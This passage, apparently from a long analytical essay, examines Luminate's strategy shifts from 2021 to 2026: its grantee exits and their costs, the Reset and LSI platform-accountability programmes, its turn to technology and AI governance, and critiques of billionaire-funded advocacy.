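Luminate described four ways of working in the new plan: funding existing organisations, helping others with new ideas, starting something where nothing existed, and running its own campaigns and court cases. For existing organisations it mentioned only "restricted and programmatic funding", which is strange because King was committed to unrestricted grants and a large share of grantees had them.

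Luminate gave AWO, a data rights agency, as an example of helping with a new idea, and the International Fund for Public Interest Media, which supports independent journalism in low- and middle-income countries, as an example of starting something.

James Deane of BBC Media Action, the charity King used to run, had called in a blog post for new money for such journalism. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, he developed the idea with Nishant Lalwani, then a managing director at Luminate, and Luminate paid for a feasibility study. The Communication Initiative's *International FUND for Public Interest Media* records that BBC Media Action published the full study in April 2020, after more than a year of consultation.

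Mark Thompson, a former head of the BBC, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, became co-chairs of the International Fund for Public Interest Media in October 2021. The Fund's first target was $100 million. Axios' *News veterans lead new global fund for public interest media* (2021) reported the launch. Lalwani later became chief executive. By September 2024 the Fund was trying to raise $150 million for the following three years, according to Axios' *International Fund for Public Interest Media looks to raise $150M* (2024).

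The International Fund for Public Interest Media had supported 144 news outlets by the end of 2025. Its *New Data Shows Resilience of Newsrooms in the Global South* reports that 72% of them had increased their income from sources other than grants, by an average of 26%, over about 17 months. That is encouraging in a year of deep cuts to international funding for journalism. But the Fund chose the outlets and reported the results itself, and it had no comparison group to show how many would have grown anyway.

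The Fund pooled money from Luminate, governments and other donors, so Luminate could help support journalism in 34 countries while its own staff focused on far fewer.

### What the changes cost grantees

Luminate admitted in the August 2021 notice that in some cases its support played "a very significant role" and that leaving "may create challenges". It promised to honour existing commitments and help grantees find a way to continue. In Western Europe, the exit affected a portfolio that Luminate had built in the UK, Germany and France since 2017. In *Insights from our Western Europe partners*, von Bertele listed local and investigative journalism, public participation, polarisation and digital rights among the portfolio's subjects.

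One British grantee was mySociety, a charity whose websites let people report broken street lights, follow their MPs and request government information. In mySociety (2022), its departing chief executive wrote that the charity found new funders as Luminate and Hewlett withdrew from the UK. It also earned money from a company that sells services to more than 30 councils. But it survived partly by working on climate change, which received the largest new grants. Money for its core work on democracy and transparency was still so scarce that he called the situation "deeply concerning".

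The best evidence on the exits as a whole is the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Luminate 2023 Exit Grantee Report* (2023). Of the 97 departing grantees the Center approached, 45 responded. Of the respondents, 30% had depended heavily on Luminate and were struggling to replace the money, and another 48% had depended on it and had few alternatives. Most expected their work to continue in some form, but a quarter expected to change it significantly and 16% didn't yet know whether it would continue. The survey could understate the damage if groups that were closing down were less likely to reply.

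Departing grantees thought more highly of Luminate's funding than of its other support. The median grant was $381,000, and 79% of respondents had unrestricted funding, a far higher share than among continuing grantees. They gave Luminate 5.80 out of 7 for a clear timeline, but 3.73 for helping them plan how to sustain the work. About half wished it had connected them with other funders. Only 15% had received help with fundraising, compared with 23% of continuing grantees. Their score for how comfortable they felt bringing a problem to Luminate was close to the lowest for any funder in the Center's records.

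Some written comments were sharper. One grantee complained that Luminate's explanation for leaving a field made it harder to persuade other donors to stay. Another objected that Luminate was ending its grants while continuing its own programmes on some of the same topics, and told it to stop "benefiting from the work of the NGO ecosystem" without paying for it. A third said it was hard when all the big funders left at once. Fortune (2023) reported that the Open Society Foundations were withdrawing from much of their European work that year, and that Alberto Alemanno, a law professor at HEC Paris, feared conservative donors would fill the gap.

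The grantees Luminate kept were divided. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Luminate 2023 Grantee Perception Report* (2023), 51% said the new direction had helped their organisation and 39% said it had hurt. First-time grantees were unsurprisingly more positive, since they had no earlier plans for the change to disrupt. One grantee thought Luminate had made the changes "with little connection to the local environment", a damaging criticism because the strategy relied on local knowledge. Another asked Luminate not to make huge shifts within less than ten years.

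Luminate's former director of partner support said it planned to respond by simplifying its paperwork, communicating more consistently and continuing its unrestricted funding and other support (Bacon, 2024, *10 (Additional) Lessons Learned for Funders Considering the Grantee Perception Report*). She did not mention keeping the same strategy for longer, and Luminate began to change direction again around the same time.

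## How technology, platforms and AI became the main concern

Luminate now describes itself as a foundation that works to make technology serve people's "needs and wellbeing". The argument for this third position starts from people's dependence on technology. A newspaper may be honest and well funded, but many of its readers find it through a search engine or a feed whose rules a company sets. A protest movement organises on services that a company can change and a government may be able to monitor. A delivery rider gets work and pay through software they can't question. A funder can support all three and still leave them dependent on the same few companies and governments, so it makes sense to try to change who controls the technology.

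Two of Luminate's partners have made the economic part of this case. Amnesty International (2025) argued that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have largely unchecked power over everything from search engines to cloud computing, and called on governments to rein them in. People vs Big Tech's *Beyond Big Tech White Paper* traces that power to infrastructure. The largest firms dominate markets such as advertising and retail, and also run the operating systems and cloud services that other businesses and many governments rely on. If that is right, fining a company for one harmful feature does not remove the source of its power.

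Control of technology affects most kinds of democracy work, including journalism, protest and elections, and that is enough to justify a specialised funder. People can still strengthen democracy without changing who controls technology. Residents of Ekurhuleni, for example, audited their toilets and got a better sanitation contract.

### Reset and the "digital lens"

Luminate had held since 2018 that data and technology "reflect existing concentrations of power" (*Data & Digital Rights 2018 2022*), but this was the starting point for only one of its four areas. In 2020 it launched Reset, an initiative on internet platforms and democracy, with the Sandler Foundation, an American funder. Reset, run by Ben Scott, grew out of earlier work in which Luminate had lobbied the Canadian government, tested ways to limit disinformation at election time, and supported digital literacy programmes in Canada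 and Colombia.

Luminate divided the work by subject. Data & Digital Rights kept open data, privacy and automated decisions, including government surveillance and the public sector's use of AI. Reset took on hate speech, disinformation and polarisation on platforms. The subjects overlapped because platforms use the personal data they collect to decide what to show people. Like the rest of Luminate, Reset made grants, but its own staff also developed policies and lobbied for them.

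Reset became fully independent on 1 January 2024. King and Scott credited it with expanding from Europe to four other parts of the world and with "supporting the passage" of two laws. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, and Britain's Online Safety Act gives platforms duties to protect users, especially children. Governments wanted both of these major laws and many groups worked on them, so it is hard to judge Reset's contribution from their passage alone. Knowing which clauses Reset proposed or saved would help.

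King and Scott had also made a broader base of funders an early measure of success. They named five funders: Luminate, the Sandler Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Skoll Foundation and the Packard Foundation. Luminate and Omidyar Network both belong to the Omidyars, and Jeff Skoll was eBay's first president, so the base was narrower than it looks.

Meanwhile Luminate had extended its interest in technology to all its teams. In its 2022 plan, Luminate called technology a "digital lens" on its work, meaning that staff in every region would consider how digital tools helped or hindered their goals. At this stage, Luminate thought technology companies were one of several forces worsening a crisis of democracy, alongside repressive governments and unrepresentative institutions. By 2026 it had come to see control of technology as the central problem.

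### How Europe regained a programme

In January 2022, five months after announcing its exit from domestic work in Western Europe, Luminate was recruiting a campaigner to work from Berlin, Brussels or Paris. According to the job posting, *Head of EU Campaigns, Platform Accountability*, the role was to support lawsuits and advocacy with public campaigns and, in the long term, to erode the platforms' "social license to operate a harmful business model". The position was part of the new programme that became LSI, the team on digital threats to democracy.

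A change in Luminate's aims in Europe helps reconcile the two decisions. Luminate had funded local journalism and public participation there for the benefit of Europeans, but now wanted to use European law against companies that operate worldwide. The organisation said LSI worked mainly in Europe because the rules there were the world's strongest and seemed the most likely to change harmful business practices. Under this approach, a German group trying to revive local democracy would have lost its funding, but a group taking a platform to court could apply.

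LSI wanted the law to stop companies from using tracking and targeting in ways that artificially amplify harmful and illegal content, and to end the automated promotion of content that is illegal, harmful or against a platform's own terms. It planned to give lawmakers technical expertise and to bring cases. It also funded campaigners who could mobilise the public, because it thought regulators would find it easier to enforce laws that people understood and supported.

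The word "harmful" is the weak point in these aims. Courts can decide what is illegal, and a platform writes its own terms, but people disagree about which lawful posts do harm. LSI's best defence is that it mostly targeted promotion, so people could still publish posts even if an algorithm no longer showed them to millions of others. There is a real difference between limiting promotion and blocking publication, but the person posting may not feel it on a service where nearly everyone reads what the algorithm selects.

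European law also has to help people outside Europe to serve Luminate's wider mission. It could do so if companies redesigned their products for everyone or other governments copied the law. But a company can also give Europeans a safer version and leave Nigerians and Indonesians with the old one. Luminate would then be spending money on the users who already had the most legal protection.

### From the 2024 strategy to the 2026 programme

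Luminate's 2022 plan was meant to last until 2027, but the foundation had replaced much of it by autumn 2024. Good Future Ancestor Studio's *Challenging Big Tech Power*, written by a consultant who ran a planning meeting for LSI, describes an "evolved strategy" of supporting people who challenge both Big Tech's unchecked power and governments' misuse of digital technology. More than 20 people attended the meeting to work out what LSI would fund in 2025.

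The rest of the organisation changed more slowly. In May 2025 Luminate wrote that it would "continue to evolve" its strategy, and its three regions were still Africa, Asia and Latin America. That October, its job advertisement *Director of People Operations* used the 2022 mission, with no mention of technology. By summer 2026 the new mission was in place and Europe had become one of four regions, with teams for the EU and the UK. A fifth programme supports organisations that work across regions.

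Luminate's *About us* sets out five topics:

- the environmental and human costs of data centres, supply chains and the energy AI uses
- privacy, and people's control over data about them
- a "healthy public square", which includes public interest media, online safety and the protection of children
- the pay and conditions of content moderators, data labellers and gig workers
- competition in digital markets, and the power of the largest companies

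The first and fourth have little precedent in either earlier plan. Luminate has narrowed its work to technology, but technology is now part of almost everything, so the work still covers subjects as different as data centres' water use and disinformation. The regional programmes widen the range further. In Latin America, for example, Luminate's *A better digital age is possible* connects digital rights with climate, labour, racial justice and election integrity. Media Defence, which provides legal help to journalists, summarises the strategy as digital rights, fair digital markets and a stronger information ecosystem.

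The number of partners hasn't fallen much either. Luminate reported 252 live partnerships in a summer 2026 job notice, *Director, Finance & Operations*. In 2023, the Center for Effective Philanthropy had approached 269 continuing and departing grantees. Luminate put its total funding since 2018 at around $370 million, or a little under $50 million a year. That is less than the $60 million King had expected to provide in 2019.

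According to the same notice, Luminate is moving from "a single funder providing unrestricted, flexible support" to several sources of income, and the new director will help make the financial case to prospective donors. Luminate will therefore have to raise money from new donors, which its departing grantees found hard. It may also find it harder to give unrestricted grants if those donors want to choose projects.

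Luminate is also making a "pivot toward a grant-centred operating model", according to its *Grants Coordinator*. The pivot is a partial retreat from the approach Luminate developed through Reset and LSI, though Luminate still plans to run its own advocacy where it can add something. The departing grantee who objected to Luminate's in-house programmes would probably have welcomed this change.

### What the AI work consists of

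Most of Luminate's AI money goes to groups that try to influence rules or inform the public. The largest AI grant with a published figure is the $1 million for the European AI & Society Fund, which pools donors' money for civil society groups. The Fund planned to use the money to support more organisations and to help people at risk from algorithmic discrimination and economic exclusion. It had also begun a €4 million programme for groups that wanted to test the EU's new technology laws, seek redress under them, and find gaps in them. The Fund's income was over €5.5 million from 17 partners, according to a recruitment notice carried by GFMD, a network for media development, so Luminate's grant was large by the Fund's standards.

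In Brazil, Luminate proposed a $500,000 agreement with Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, for work on AI governance. In Nigeria, it gave Big Cabal Media a two-year grant for Citizen, a publication that explains public affairs to young people. The grant is meant to help readers follow decisions about AI and digital rights. It shows that the new strategy keeps parts of the old ones. Luminate might have funded the same newsroom in 2019 under its Independent Media programme, but without specifying the subject.

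Luminate has also used opinion surveys. One found that Europeans feared AI's threat to elections. Another, which Luminate ran with the polling company Ipsos in Indonesia, found that people were fairly aware of the dangers of AI-generated disinformation but many did not realise how vulnerable they were to it. Surveys like these can show politicians that voters care about the subject, but not that AI has changed an election result, because people can worry about fake videos without having seen one or changed their vote.

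Neither Luminate's five topics nor the AI grants described here include work on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. LSI did publish a post about "AI safety", but its title linked the term to democracy and human rights. Luminate's choice is reasonable for a funder whose staff and partners know about rights, media and regulation. However, its focus on who controls AI leaves out the concern, shared by many researchers who worry about catastrophe, that nobody will control it.

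### How much of the money goes to technology

Luminate's grants database allows a rough estimate of how many of its grants concern technology. Of 19 consecutive entries from Archivi.ng to Five Arts Centre, which include grants from 2024, nine are clearly about the effects or governance of technology. One is a $1,156,000 grant to ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, to train people around the world to press for open digital markets. Four are borderline, such as a grant to a Latin American investigative outlet that included a workshop on Big Tech. The other six have no obvious connection to technology. They include support for Bersih, which campaigns for institutional reform in Malaysia, and for Black women leaders in Latin America.

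By that count, between 47% and 68% of the grants were for technology. From 2014 to 2018, Data & Digital Rights had 28% of the organisations and 33% of the money in the three areas for which Luminate published figures. Including Financial Transparency would have lowered those shares. Technology's share has therefore probably risen by at least half and may have doubled. The estimate can't be more exact, because nineteen grants is a small sample and the earlier figure is for a programme that also paid for open data.

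The new focus may leave older democracy work without money. These grants show that Luminate was still funding some of it around 2024, but the 2026 topics have no obvious place for Bersih, or for Extituto, a Colombian group that trains new political leaders. In May 2025 Luminate published a tribute to Temblores, a Colombian human rights group, that reads like a farewell. Its headline began "Looking back", and its introduction mentioned the changing strategy.

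Journalism is in a better position, because Luminate still lists public interest media as part of a healthy public square. But its reasons for funding journalism have changed. In 2025, Luminate staff members Alexandra Buccianti and Samantha Choo argued for public interest media as a way to hold technology companies to account. An outlet that investigates hospitals or land deals could be just as valuable to its readers but fit the strategy less well.

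### Omidyar Network's separate programme

Readers can easily mistake money from elsewhere in The Omidyar Group for Luminate's, because Omidyar Network turned to technology in the same year. In July 2024 Omidyar Network announced a focus on steering digital technology towards "shared humanity", and its *Frequently Asked Questions* gave generative AI as a reason for urgency. It had spent the previous six years on reforming capitalism, building "cultures of belonging" and responsible technology, according to its *Three important lessons we're applying to our new tech-focused strategy* (2024). Even the consultant who worked with LSI that autumn described Luminate as part of Omidyar Network, six years after the two had separated.

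Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Omidyar Network, but not Luminate, among the ten founding partners of Humanity AI, a coalition of mostly American foundations. Omidyar Network's chief executive, Michele Jawando, co-chairs the coalition, which is putting $500 million into AI in the public interest, The Republic reported in March 2026. Jawando wants to influence state legislatures and support research that uses AI for ordinary people's benefit. Her predecessor said she "rarely jumps to the oppositional card first", a description that would not suit LSI. AI Collaborative, another Omidyar Group initiative, is among the supporters quoted in European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

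The two strategies could complement each other, with Omidyar Network building alliances in the US while Luminate supports lawsuits and regulators' work in Europe, as well as groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the Omidyars have now concentrated two of their organisations on the same subject, so a mistake about its importance would affect both.

### Whether European law changes the companies

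Luminate's theory depends on companies behaving differently once the laws are in force, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Ranking Digital Rights scores large technology companies on what they disclose about their governance and their policies on free expression and privacy. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) reported that the latest Ranking Digital Rights index found small improvements in transparency, but that for many companies it was largely "business as usual". Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made some of the clearest gains, but their main markets are in China, so European law is unlikely to be the reason.

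The index is an imperfect test because it relies on what companies publish, and a platform could change its algorithm without disclosing much more about it. The Digital Services Act had also applied in full for only about a year, and a first round of investigations and court cases can easily take longer. Still, Luminate had said in 2018 that it would think again if companies paid their fines and carried on as before, and it is hard to argue that the companies have met that standard yet.

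The laws may also be getting weaker. The European AI & Society Fund has advertised a briefing for donors on how civil society is resisting "Europe's tech regulation rollback". LSI chose Europe for the strength of its rules, so a rollback would remove much of its reason for being there. But it could also make the grants more useful in the short term, because defending a law takes organisations that know it well. Luminate would then be paying to protect what its partners had already won, and might have little to show for it beyond preventing losses.

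### Objections to the funder

Luminate objects to a few people having so much power over public life, but its own money comes from one technology billionaire, Pierre Omidyar. His fortune pays for campaigns, lawsuits and advice to lawmakers in countries where he can't vote. A European who dislikes a resulting law can vote against the politicians who passed it but has no say over the foundation that promoted it.

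Luminate's defenders can fairly reply that companies lobby on the same laws with far more money, and that without philanthropic funding the people whom platforms harm would often have nobody to speak for them. Elected legislators still make the decision, and Luminate has an independent board, though the board offers limited protection when one couple provides the budget. A wider group of donors would weaken the objection, if Luminate can find them.

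Conservative publishers have a more specific complaint about the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates news sites on their risk of spreading disinformation so that advertisers can avoid the riskiest. They attack the Index as a blacklist that deprives outlets of advertising because of their opinions. InfluenceWatch, which is run by the conservative American think tank Capital Research Center, lists Reset as one of the Index's donors. The Index's supporters answer that advertisers are free to decide where their money goes and need information to do so.

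Reset had several funders, so its donation doesn't show that Luminate's money reached the Index. Luminate still bears some responsibility, because a company it owned housed Reset until 2024. Rating news sites is also hard to reconcile with Luminate's rule against interfering in editorial decisions. An outlet that expects to lose advertising over a poor rating has a reason to change what it publishes, even if nobody at Reset or Luminate contacts its editor.
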